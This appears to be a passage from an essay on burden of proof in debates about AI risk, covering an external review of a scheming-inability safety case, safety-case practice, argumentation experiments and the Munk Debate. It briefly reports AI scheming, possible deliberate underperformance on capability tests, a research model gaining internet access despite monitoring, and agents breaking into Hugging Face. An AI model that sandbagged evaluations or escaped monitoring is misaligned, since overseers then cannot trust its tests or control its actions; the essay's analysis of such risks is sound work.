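This argument has the same form as Hales's argument about unicorns, and its conclusion follows if its premises are true. Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week for three months reviewing those premises, and reported their findings in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026).

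The reviewers cited two accidents against the first premise. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the United Kingdom alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Both accidents required only access to an important system and a failure of the ordinary controls, not stealth.

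These examples do not quite refute the premise. Knight Capital's loss was below the $1 billion that the reviewers themselves adopted as a threshold for severe harm. The CrowdStrike update was an honest mistake, whereas an AI that planned such damage would have to hide its intentions at least until the update went out. But it might have to hide them only once and briefly, which could take much less skill than years of undetected sabotage. Google DeepMind had supported the premise mainly by observing that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging the company, which the reviewers reasonably called an intuitive analogy.

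The second premise rested on tests of the model's abilities. The reviewers judged the tests moderate evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably do the tasks it was given, but only weak evidence that it lacked the same abilities in real use. They also noted that there was no proof that the model had not deliberately underperformed. Taken literally, this objection could be met only by proving a negative, which may be impossible. The reviewers could more usefully have said how small the chance of deliberate underperformance had to be.

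They also found the main claim too vague to test. Google DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", or said whether "AI model" included the tools and memory that the model might use. It said the case covered "internal deployment" without saying whether that meant one research team or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. It also did not say what would make the case invalid. The argument relies on the model lacking certain abilities, yet the company is trying to improve some of them because they make the product more useful.

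Google DeepMind had claimed that Gemini 2.5 Pro was safe, so the reviewers had only to show that the company's reasons fell short. They did not show that the model was dangerous. They admitted that they could not tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide anything or had written it as a research exercise, and they held it to the stricter standard for a real decision. They also praised the company for publishing an argument clear enough to criticise; a bare announcement that the model was safe would have given them nothing to review.

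### Safe design and clean tests

Feakins and colleagues, who study safety engineering and law at the University of York, object more generally that AI developers have borrowed the name "safety case" without much of the practice. In their view, the typical AI safety case argues that a model is safe to release because its developer looked for problems at the end of development and found none. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and the final tests are only part of the evidence. They think the safety argument for an AI model should likewise begin before training and continue until the developer retires the model.

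This is good advice, especially since passing tests is weaker evidence of safety for an AI system than for an aircraft engine. A developer could record, for example, why it left certain dangerous material out of the training data. But aircraft engineers know from long experience which design decisions make an engine safe. AI developers know much less about which training decisions make a model safe, so even a full record of those decisions would be weaker evidence than a similar record for an engine.

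Feakins and colleagues also want developers to state the *residual risk*, the danger that remains after precautions, and to name someone who accepts it. British safety law requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means a company may stop reducing a risk when the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

They suggest that this principle helps with a puzzle about extinction, a harm so great that even a negligible chance of it seems unacceptable. The principle does not help if the harm is infinite, because then no cost would be disproportionate to even the slightest reduction in risk. If we treat extinction as an enormous but finite harm, the principle works, though it would require developers to spend a great deal on small reductions in risk.

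They also warn about "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise for approving whatever the company already wanted to do. Outside review helps protect against this, as does writing down beforehand which results would stop the project.

OpenAI has moved towards safety cases since the Hugging Face break-in. In September 2026 it wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing a major run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power will be hard. This is candid, but to turn the aspiration into a standard of proof, OpenAI would also have to say how far short of the ideal a safety case may fall before training has to stop.

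That November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards from training to public release. A model must now pass one safety review before it moves from research to staff use and another before public release. Each review covers the model and its safeguards, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is too weak, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) reports.

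OpenAI's new claim that it can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt is useful because it is bounded. Anyone with access could test it by giving the order many times and timing the result. But the 35 seconds begin only when somebody gives the order. On 20 September, when a research model gained limited access to the internet, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, yet the work continued for another two and a half hours. OpenAI now halts such work automatically when its monitoring detects an internet connection. A safety case for this kind of research would therefore also need an estimate of how often the monitoring would miss a connection.

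## Telling fair from unfair shifts of the burden

A developer who writes a safety case takes on a burden of proof and explains how they will meet it. People can also try to win an argument by giving the other side a burden that nobody could meet. Richard Gaskins described this tactic in *Burdens of Proof in Modern Discourse* (1992). He thought the argument "I am right, because you cannot prove that I am wrong" had become increasingly common in public debate.

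Garver (1994), in a review of Gaskins's book, illustrates the tactic with abortion. One person says nobody knows for sure when life begins, so we should assume it begins at conception. Another says nobody knows, so people should decide for themselves. Both start from the same ignorance, and the conclusion depends on who has the burden of proof. The same happens when one person says nobody knows what a superintelligence would do, so nobody should build one, and another says nobody knows, so nobody should regulate it.

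Gaskins thought tactics for shifting the burden of proof work best when no one notices them, because an advocate can then get the effect of a new rule while seeming to talk only about evidence. Klass and Faigenbaum (1994), in *The Enlightenment of Dialectics*, quote his complaint that modern tribunals "appear to sharpen existing divisions" instead of settling them. He wanted both sides to give the tactics up. Garver is less sure, because some of these arguments might still be convincing when made openly. Garver seems right, since one side has to lose when a decision is due and the evidence doesn't settle the question.

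Solum (1994), in *You Prove It! Why Should I?*, gives an example of a fair shift of the burden. Jane told her friends that her will left everything to one of her two sons. After her death, a servant sees her son Tom take the will from the safe, read it and burn it. Without a will, Tom and his brother Bill would each inherit half. A court will infer that the will favoured Bill, because Tom would otherwise have had little reason to burn it, and Tom must then prove that it didn't. This is fair because Tom kept the court from knowing what the will said and stood to gain from that.

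### Moves to watch for

Pigliucci and Boudry (2013), in *Prove it! The Burden of Proof Game in Science vs. Pseudoscience Disputes*, find that sceptics and believers in things like UFOs often tell each other they have the burden of proof as little more than a rhetorical move. They would assign the burden by asking relevant experts how plausible each claim is. This works for UFOs, because most astronomers think alien visits are exceedingly improbable. It is much less useful for AI, because researchers' estimates of the chance of extinction have ranged from 0% to 100%.

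Pigliucci and Boudry also warn sceptics not to set a standard that is impossible to meet. Türk's call for "cast-iron guarantees" of AI safety sets one, if he meant it literally. Some opponents of regulation have come close to doing the same. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes a letter against the California bill SB 1047 in which Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress objected that there was "little scientific evidence" of advanced models causing mass casualties or creating harmful weapons. Researchers can look for evidence about weapons in advance, but there would be no evidence of mass casualties until they occurred.

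Another move is to raise the standard after someone has met it. Pigliucci and Boudry report that when biologists met creationists' challenge to describe possible intermediate forms of a complex organ, the creationists asked for the organ's actual evolutionary history. A milder case appears in *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible. The writer complains of a "thorough lack of any evidence" behind many predictions that AI will soon match human abilities. When a reader mentioned benchmarks and METR's measurements of the tasks AI can complete, the writer answered that evidence means high-quality studies that other studies have confirmed. The writer may have meant this all along, but it is a much higher standard than "any evidence".

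Raising a standard is fair if something new shows that the old one was too low. For example, testers who used to accept good behaviour in a test now have reason to ask whether the model recognised the test.

People also defend a weak claim and then act on a strong one. In September 2026, President Trump called himself "the Hoax Buster" and mocked the idea that "Robots will be marching into our Cities", according to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026). That idea is easy to doubt, but ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that he also called any effort to limit the technology part of a conspiracy. Someone can find the idea of marching robots absurd and still want limits on AI agents that break into other companies' computers.

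In one passage, Casper and colleagues, who favour regulation, hold themselves to a lower standard than their opponents. They tell readers not to jump to conclusions from quotations taken out of context, but later they print three quotations, about tobacco, climate change and AI, with the subjects blacked out, and invite readers to guess which is which.

If the stakes are large enough, any probability can seem enough to justify action, as in Pascal's mugging. People who want faster AI development can argue this way too. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) reports that the investor David Sacks helped build Trump's AI policy around China as the overriding threat. When the White House considered a 90-day review of the most advanced models before release, Sacks and industry leaders warned that three months was an eternity and could slow American companies while China raced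 ahead. Trump then weakened the plan. If losing to China is an immeasurable disaster, no safety check justifies even a short delay. People who argue this way should estimate how much the delay would change the chance of losing.

### The demand for evidence-based policy

Casper and colleagues object when people appeal to "evidence-based policy" to postpone rules that would make AI companies more open, because without those rules the missing evidence may never arrive. They don't object to using evidence to make policy.

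Casper and colleagues criticise *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), in which Rishi Bommasani and sixteen colleagues wrote that risks should "meet a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal policy". It sets four milestones: a list of the ways AI could do harm, research on how much risk AI adds in each case, a list of possible policies, and a plan for choosing among them as conditions change. Casper and colleagues think these milestones are too vague for anyone to tell when researchers have reached them. A public database of AI risks arguably met the first one before the article appeared.

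Such a demand could delay action indefinitely, as it did for tobacco and fossil fuels. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer wrote that climate science was "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". Casper and colleagues say that in both debates industry promoted biased research and insisted that there wasn't enough evidence to act. S. J. Green, who had helped run British American Tobacco's campaign as its head of research, later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

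This history is a good reason to ask anyone who wants more evidence what would satisfy them. It doesn't show that they are stalling, because an honest scientist with poor data would also ask for more. The comparison also leaves out the times when people were right to ask for more evidence, just as a list of technology scares leaves out the warnings that came true. And researchers in 1965 could compare death rates among smokers and non-smokers, but nobody can yet do a similar study of superintelligence.

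Casper and colleagues have a better argument, which doesn't depend on tobacco. They distinguish *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from *process* regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring nutrition facts on the package is process regulation. Ignorance about a risk is a reason to require the label, even though it can also be a reason to postpone a ban.

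For example, Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023, and Microsoft never published a report explaining why. Companies also have a reason not to write dangers down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a possible design fault could later help someone sue the company. A company that follows this advice benefits from everyone else's ignorance, as Tom would have benefited from burning the will. It would be fair to require the company to keep such records and to hold missing ones against it.

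Casper and colleagues propose fifteen measures of this kind, including registering the most advanced models and reporting serious incidents. They present all fifteen as ways to produce evidence, but one is also meant to push companies towards the industry's best practice, by letting courts compare their safety documents with those of competitors. That may be a good idea, but it needs a separate defence.

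The two groups disagree less than they appear to. Bommasani and colleagues want a high standard only for policies that are hard to reverse, and they support incident reporting. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can justify postponing substantive rules. They mainly disagree about whether governments should make companies disclose more now.

### What it costs to act without evidence

The forum post argues that acting on weak evidence wastes money that could do good elsewhere. A donor who gives to an AI project can't give the same money to a health charity with a proven record. The post therefore rejects the choice the "evidence dilemma" seems to offer governments between acting on AI and doing nothing, because people could act on a better-understood problem instead.

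The post also criticises arguments that people use in place of evidence, including stories such as *AI 2027* and the parables in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. In one parable, a king threatens to execute alchemists who fail to turn lead into gold. The writer first thought the gold stood for godlike AI, which companies were trying in vain to make, but Yudkowsky and Soares meant it to stand for alignment. A story that fits either conclusion can't be evidence for one over the other.

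The writer also criticises home-made forecasting models. When the writer's city plans a railway, supporters and opponents each adjust the expected number of passengers until the figures favour their side. A forecast of AI progress with many adjustable assumptions is open to the same manipulation. The writer also warns against using evidence about one thing to support a claim about another, such as treating progress in programming as evidence of progress in everything. This warning is sound, but an AI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, so progress clearly isn't limited to programming.

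One reader noticed that the post asks for academic consensus but relies on two blog posts to criticise the model behind *AI 2027*. If blog posts are good enough evidence against a forecast, they may also be good enough evidence for one. Another reader pointed out that better evidence for one cause doesn't show that it does more good. Suppose a health charity reliably does 10 units of good, while an AI project that costs the same has a 1% chance of doing 5,000, which comes to 50 on average. A donor who halves that average because the evidence is weak gets 25 and should still choose the AI project, but if she cuts it to a tenth, she gets 5 and should choose the charity.

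Weak evidence is therefore a reason to lower an estimate, and the disagreement is about how much to lower it. The writer is better justified in requiring stronger evidence for drastic measures than for cheap ones, and would be happy for governments to prepare for AI threats as part of general emergency planning, as Finland does for threats of all kinds.

### The dispute over motives

People sometimes explain why the other side is making a claim instead of answering it. Both sides of the AI debate did this in the autumn of 2026.

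Sacks suggested that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Trump asked why the heads of AI companies would ever want regulation (Stan, 2026, *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*). From the left, Ahmadzai (2026) wrote in *Is the AI Threat a Corporate Strategy?* that the alarm was "not driven by concerns for human welfare" and that talk of AI "going rogue" lets companies escape blame for bad designs. Bode (2026) wrote in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* that the press coverage misdirects attention from the collapse of public-interest regulators.

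Ahmadzai has a point about blame, whatever the companies' motives are. OpenAI is responsible for its careless test even if its agents chose to break into Hugging Face. But that responsibility doesn't make the agents harmless, just as a dog that bites someone isn't harmless because its owner is responsible. Trump's question also has an innocent answer. A company may be afraid to slow down unless its competitors have to slow down too.

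Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that the warnings came before there was money to be made. Dario Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in shares by resigning. Alexander also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median estimate in the 2023 survey was 5%.

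This is good evidence against a corporate plot. The survey is also some evidence about the risk itself, but Amodei's early worries mainly show that he is sincere. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, accepts that the people giving the warnings are sincere but says their sincerity is no reason for the rest of us to believe them.

The opposite accusation followed within weeks. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) collected more than 10,000 posts from X and sorted them into nine lines of attack on people who warn about AI. Each became more common immediately after Coxon resigned. Johnston attributes much of this to accounts with ties to the AI industry, its political groups and the White House, but concedes that safety groups are well funded too and that some of the busiest critics have no known industry ties.

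The posts show what people said, but not whether anyone paid them to say it. Coxon's announcement had 173 million views, so it would probably have drawn many critics even if nobody had organised them. Johnston also selected accounts that were promoting the attacks, so the sample can't show how much criticism came from other people. But there is money on the critics' side. Basu reports that Sacks has endorsed an election campaign worth more than $100 million to support Trump's AI policy and punish candidates who want tougher rules.

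Suppose both accusations are true, so that Anthropic scripted Coxon's resignation and investors paid for every post against him. We still wouldn't know whether AI is likely to kill anyone. Sacks would still have to give a reason to think the fears are false, and Coxon a reason to think they are true.

Motives matter more when we have to take someone's word. Pigliucci and Boudry give the example of Daryl Bem, a distinguished psychologist who published experiments that seemed to show psychic powers. His known sympathy for the paranormal was a good reason to suspect a mistake, but other researchers' failure to replicate his results was stronger evidence. Similarly, it was fair to ask what Coxon stood to gain from describing his colleagues' beliefs until some of them confirmed his account.

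Anyone who alleges a conflict of interest has to show that it exists and that it affected the result. Pigliucci and Boudry apply this rule to people who say that climate scientists agree with each other to protect their funding. Casper and colleagues do the first part well, naming five of Bommasani's co-authors, including a vice-president at Meta, whose company positions the article didn't list. Readers should know about these positions, but they don't settle whether drastic policies need strong evidence.

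### A test for a fair shift

Three questions can help to decide whether someone is shifting the burden of proof fairly:

1. Did they first give reasons for their own claim?
2. Did they state a standard that somebody could meet?
3. Would they accept the same rule if the positions were reversed?

The third question allows unequal burdens. Tom has to prove more than Bill because Tom burned the will, but he should agree that Bill would have had to prove more if Bill had burned it.

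Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in 2024 that governments should depart from existing rules only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI", meaning the risks it adds to those of existing computer systems. His reason was that the discussion of these risks still consisted mostly of research questions and hypotheticals. But nobody could know that they had met the standard of "understanding" these risks. He also probably would not accept the same rule for companies, which would have to understand the risks before releasing a model. He could make the demand fair by naming a result that would change his mind and accepting a comparable test for releasing models. For example, he could agree to support new rules on biology if a trial found that AI at least doubled novices' success in the laboratory.

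Coxon asked researchers whether they wanted to start training a superintelligence "without a rigorous understanding of its mind". He had given some reasons, though thin ones: his colleagues' fears and the break-in at Hugging Face. His standard is as vague as Casado's, since nobody has a rigorous understanding of a human mind. He does better on the third question, because he could apply the rule to anyone about to do something irreversible, and governments can usually lift a pause. A standard that a company could try to meet might require it to predict, from a model's internal workings, when the model will break the rules in tests it has never seen, and might specify how often the predictions must be right.

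## How audiences decide who has to prove the point

An audience may expect a speaker to prove more or less than she should have to. Researchers have studied how ordinary people assign the burden of proof, usually by showing students short written disagreements and asking what they think of the speakers.

### Speaking first

In *Informal Reasoning and Burden of Proof* (1996), the psychologists Jeremy Bailenson and Lance Rips had people read dialogues between two speakers and choose which one had the greater burden of proof. Readers gave more of the burden to whoever made the first claim. They sometimes gave less to a speaker who finished with a challenge such as "What's your evidence?"

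To rule out the possibility that the people who spoke first just had worse arguments, Bailenson and Rips (1997), in *Claim Strength and Burden of Proof*, wrote nine six-line arguments in two versions each. In one version of the abortion argument, Ted opens by saying abortion should be legal, Ron says it should not, and they take turns giving two reasons each. In the other version, Ron opens, but both men make the same claims. Forty-eight students read one version of each argument and chose the speaker who had "got more to do" to prove himself correct.

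They chose the first speaker in 58% of the arguments. Chance would rarely produce that result over 432 judgements, but the effect is modest. The figure would be the same if one judgement in six went to the first speaker automatically and the rest split evenly.

Bailenson (1997), in *Claim Strength and Burden of Proof in Interactive Arguments*, reports the same percentage from the same number of students, so the two papers probably describe one experiment. Other students had rated the claims beforehand, and he replaced some claims in six of the nine arguments to make the two sides equally convincing. He also mentions that in the earlier experiments the first speaker was at a disadvantage no matter who made the final claim, so giving the first speaker the last word may not be enough to make up for having started.

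Bailenson and Rips suggest that the first speaker sets up the whole argument, while the second only has to respond to it. They also found that readers rated opening claims as weaker when they saw them as part of an argument. On a seven-point scale of strength, the claims scored 3.09 alone, 2.67 in a two-sided argument, and 2.50 when the rest of the argument only supported them. Bailenson and Rips think that further discussion makes readers notice questions about the opening claim. A bare statement like "Abortions should be legal" may also seem weak next to the reasons for it.

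The experiment shows that people tend to see the first speaker as further from having proved their case, but not that people think the first speaker has a duty to prove it. The students could have thought that Ted had more work ahead of him without thinking that he was obliged to do it. Kauffeld's lecturer, for example, needed good reasons to persuade a student to choose mathematics but didn't owe him any.

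Readers tended to give less of the burden to a speaker whose claims they found strong. Bailenson and Rips call this link unreliable in two-sided arguments, whereas Bailenson reports reliable correlations of 0.32 for the middle claims and 0.39 for the final ones. In both papers, the strength of the opening claims was a poor guide to who got the burden. A review article, *Reasoning Dialogues*, concludes that people's judgements of the burden depend on the structure of a conversation as well as on what the speakers claim.

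### "Explain to me why he isn't"

People are much less divided about a speaker who refuses to defend a claim. Van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels (2009), in *The Opening Stage*, tested whether ordinary people share the pragma-dialectical rule that anyone who advances a standpoint must defend it on request. In one dialogue, a speaker calls the listener's friend a little sneaky. When the listener asks why, the speaker replies, "Explain to me why he isn't then." This shifts the burden of proof onto the listener, who has only asked a question and has no claim to defend.

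Thirty-nine students rated how reasonable the last remark was in 48 dialogues like this one, a quarter of which contained no fallacy. In a second experiment, 32 students rated speakers who evaded the burden of proof by treating their claim as self-evident. One speaker says that the Dutch government should have done everything possible to save the aircraft maker Fokker and, when asked why, replies, "That speaks for itself." A higher score means the students found the remark more reasonable.

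| Last remark | At home | In politics | In science | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts the burden | 2.52 | 2.01 | 2.58 | 2.37 |
| Evades the burden | 3.45 | 3.03 | 2.63 | 3.04 |

Remarks without a fallacy averaged 4.51 in the first experiment and 4.68 in the second. The students rated shifting the burden about as harshly as a direct personal attack. About three-quarters of those who explained their ratings could say more or less what was wrong, and several came close to stating the rule that whoever makes a claim has to prove it.

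Rudeness could have explained the low scores, since the speaker ignores a polite question. To check, van Eemeren and colleagues repeated the second experiment with 47 students and collected 301 written explanations. About 52% appealed to the duty to give reasons and only 5% to politeness, though the researchers found more than a third of the explanations impossible to interpret.

The students were far more forgiving when a speaker answered criticism by accusing the critic of the same fault. In political dialogues, they rated this reply 4.33 in the first experiment and 4.78 in the second, about as high as they rated the sound remarks. They considered it clearly unreasonable only in scientific discussions. An AI executive who calls for stricter safety rules can therefore expect to hear that his own company is also racing to build AI. Much of the audience may accept that as an answer, although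 it is irrelevant to whether the rules are needed.

Only one person makes a claim in these dialogues, whereas most arguments about AI risk are mixed disputes, in which both sides make one. *I Don't Have Anything To Prove Here* (2002), by the same research group, studied mixed disputes with 70 Dutch pupils aged 17 and 18. In one example, Eric wants to raise the speed limit to 150 kilometres an hour and Peter wants to keep it at 120. When Eric asks for Peter's reasons, Peter says that Eric should explain why it should be 150. The researchers tried not to reveal who had spoken first, because they suspected that pupils would expect that person to give reasons first.

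The pupils thought it unreasonable for Peter to refuse to give reasons, but they were less strict with people defending an existing policy or a common belief. This agrees only partly with Whately, because the pupils still expected those people to give some reasons. They made a full exception for someone accused of cheating on a partner. They found it reasonable for him to say that he had nothing to prove, presumably because it is hard to prove that you haven't cheated.

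The researchers also had some of the speakers justify their refusal, for example by pointing out that the other person was proposing a new plan, but this made no significant difference. A speaker who says the burden of proof is on the other side may therefore gain little by explaining why.

### How much the evidence and the source count

People also have to decide when an argument is good enough. In 2004, Oaksford and Hahn tested their probabilistic account of missing evidence on readers. Their dialogues included an argument that a drug had no side effects because tests had found none. Readers found it more convincing after fifty tests than after one, and also when the listener in the dialogue already leaned towards the conclusion. In *The rationality of informal argumentation*, Hahn and Oaksford (2007) extended the approach to other textbook fallacies, such as begging the question, and argued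 that each can be weak or strong depending on its content.

Hahn and colleagues repeated the 2004 experiment in 2005 with new topics and 73 students and staff at Cardiff University. In one dialogue, Adam says he is "fairly convinced" that privatising public transport is beneficial, and Brenda tells him he can be certain, citing either a research body or passers-by in a television street interview. In another version, Adam only "sort of" believes the claim at first. Participants rated how convinced Adam should be at the end, from 0 to 10.

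The source made by far the largest difference. Arguments with a reliable source averaged 5.58, and those with an unreliable one averaged 3.21. Adam's starting belief hardly mattered, with averages of 4.47 when he was fairly convinced and 4.32 when he was less sure. But the experiment doesn't show that sources generally matter more than starting beliefs, because the two sources, a research body and some passers-by, differed much more than the two beliefs, "fairly convinced" and "sort of believe".

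These averages are odd. Adam starts out fairly convinced and then hears another argument for his view, so he should end up at least fairly convinced, but a score of 4.47 out of 10 seems closer to doubt. Participants may have rated the strength of Brenda's argument and forgotten what Adam already believed. Listeners who do the same with AI risk will reject a modest argument because it doesn't prove the conclusion by itself, even when it should raise their confidence a little.

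A second experiment by the same team, with 72 students, tested arguments of the form "nobody has said it isn't so, therefore it is". Students usually rated these as weak, with an average of 3.36. Ratings were much higher when the source would probably have reported it if the conclusion were false. When a library catalogue did not list a book as missing, students rated the conclusion that it was on the shelf at 6.16. So people have a rough sense of when a lack of contrary reports is evidence. An audience that hears "no one has found anything dangerous in this model" will probably want to know who looked. A developer that tested its own model should expect to persuade fewer people than an outside tester with the same result.

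### From the laboratory to the stage

All of these experiments used short written exchanges on subjects in which the readers had little at stake. Nearly all the participants were students or school pupils. The speakers were strangers, so readers had no reputations to go by, and nobody interrupted. The results are therefore good evidence that the order of speaking or a closing challenge can affect the burden of proof when everything else is equal, but poor evidence of how large the effects would be when the speaker is a famous scientist and half the audience has already chosen a side.

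*Burden Of Proof: A Negociable Argumentative 'Chore'* (1998) describes French television debates about subjects such as astrology and UFOs as quite violent verbal exchanges. It suggests that people would be less reluctant to take on the burden of proof in a friendlier discussion. Listeners also differ in how well they judge such exchanges. In *Individual differences in distinguishing licit from illicit ways of discharging the burden*, Ricco (2011) studied this by showing college students four types of reply to a challenge, only some of which were legitimate defences.

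### The Munk Debate

On 22 June 2023, an audience in Toronto heard a Munk Debate on the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Max Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio argued for it, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against. Audience support for the motion fell from 67% before the debate to 64% afterwards, while opposition rose from 33% to 36%. LeCun and Mitchell won because the Munk Debates give victory to the side that gains more support.

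This scoring rule also sets a burden of proof. If the final majority had decided the winner, LeCun and Mitchell would have needed a net gain of more than 17 points, which meant winning over about a quarter of the people who had disagreed with them. Under the actual rule, they won with any net gain, while Tegmark and Bengio had to increase a majority that was already large.

| Rule for winning | Winner in Toronto | What the less popular side has to do |
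|---|---|---|
| Most votes at the end | Tegmark and Bengio, by 64% to 36% | Win over enough people to become the majority |
| Largest gain | LeCun and Mitchell, by 3 points | Win over more people than it loses |

The gain rule favours whichever side starts out less popular, although it sounds fairer because it measures what the speakers achieved during the debate. Suppose each side persuaded exactly one in ten of the people who had disagreed with it. LeCun and Mitchell would gain 6.7 points and lose 3.3, because they had twice as many opponents to convert. The final vote would be about 64% to 36%. This matches the actual vote, which is therefore what we would expect if both sides had been equally persuasive.

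Tegmark and Bengio would have had to persuade audience members who disagreed with them at about twice the other side's rate just to draw. We cannot tell whether they did better than the other side without knowing how each person voted both times, because a three-point change could come from a few people switching or from hundreds switching in both directions. The gain rule also rewards dishonest voting, because a supporter who votes against her own side before the debate and for it afterwards counts as a convert.

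The wording of the motion also affected the burden of proof. "Poses an existential threat" doesn't specify how probable the catastrophe has to be. Someone could agree with LeCun that people would work out how to make advanced AI safe and still vote for the motion, reasoning that a danger engineers haven't yet removed is a threat. LeCun's side would have had to defend that prediction if the motion had been something like "AI companies can be trusted to keep advanced AI under control." The audience might have learned more from that debate, even with the same four speakers.

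Pinker's complaint that public debates are a spectator sport has some merit here, because the Toronto vote doesn't show that the risk is small or that the sceptics had the better arguments. But two-thirds of the audience already thought AI was an existential threat before the debate began. Those people had chosen to attend, so they may not represent the public, but LeCun and Mitchell could hardly have told them that the warning was an unusual view among them.

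### What a poll question takes for granted

Polls can place the burden of proof just as debate motions do. In the Future of Life Institute's poll on superintelligence, most Americans wanted nobody to develop it until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The word "until" makes a halt the starting point, and leaves developers to supply what would end it. Consider two other questions a pollster could ask:

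- Should AI companies have to show that a powerful system is safe before they release it?
- Should the government have to show that an AI system is dangerous before it stops a release?

Many people might agree both that a company should have to show an AI system is safe before selling it and that a government should have to show the system is dangerous before banning it, because either rule would make a powerful organisation justify itself. But when nobody has shown anything either way, the first rule would keep the system off the market and the second would let the company sell it. A campaigner for regulation could commission a poll on the first rule, an industry group could commission one on the second, and each could report a large majority.

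A better question would describe the case where the rules disagree: "If tests can't establish whether a system is safe or dangerous, should the company be allowed to release it?" The answers would show who people think should bear the burden of proof in that case. Pollsters could also put each of the original questions to a different half of the sample, to see how much of the majority depends on the wording.

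Even the better question leaves out the consequences of requiring proof. Some people who want proof of safety would change their minds if getting it delayed a useful medical system by two years, and some who want proof of danger would change theirs if the system could help someone make a weapon. "Safe" is also vague, so two people who both say yes may want very different standards of proof.

### The burden of sounding strange

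Audiences can demand much more or much less proof from a speaker than they should. For example, a researcher might tell a city council that AI could cause a catastrophe, and a businessman might reply that new technology always works out. His claim is more sweeping, but if the councillors have heard it many times and have never heard hers, they may question her for half an hour without asking him for any evidence.

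The Dutch pupils' leniency towards common beliefs suggests that this would happen, though they didn't go as far as the councillors. Sometimes an audience is right to be harder on the unfamiliar claim, since strangeness can be a sign that a claim is false. But familiarity also depends on what people happen to have read, so an audience like the one in Toronto might treat the same researcher and businessman the opposite way.

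If the researcher wants to persuade the council, she has to meet the burden it gives her, even if it is unfair. Complaining probably wouldn't help, since the Dutch pupils were unmoved by explanations of why the other side should go first. She can answer the questions and then ask the businessman what supports "always". He has a duty to defend that claim even if no one on the council would have thought to ask.

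If she opens with "AI could kill everyone", the councillors will scrutinise that sentence most closely before she has supported it. She could start with the break-in at Hugging Face, which they can read about for themselves, and then explain why she thinks more capable systems could do worse. Bailenson and Rips did not test this order, so its benefit is only a reasonable guess. She should still say plainly what she believes, because councillors who discover later that she was talking about extinction will trust her less. Since sources matter so much to listeners, she would also do well to cite an investigation by someone with no stake in her conclusion.

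She should avoid replying "prove that it's safe, then" to someone who has only asked for her reasons. The demand is fair when made to a company that is about to release a system, but the students in the Netherlands disliked this kind of reply to a simple question as much as a personal insult. The businessman should be equally wary of saying "everyone knows that".

A moderator can correct some of the unfairness beforehand by tossing a coin to decide who speaks first and asking each speaker to state in one sentence what they are claiming and how sure they are. If one speaker challenges the other in the last minute, the other should get time to answer, because a closing "What's your evidence?" may help the challenger even when good evidence exists.

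If the audience will vote, they should know the scoring rule before anyone speaks. Asking people for a probability before and after the debate, and comparing each person's two answers, would be better still. A show of hands would miss a listener who moves from 2% to 6%, because she would vote against "AI will probably cause a catastrophe" both times.
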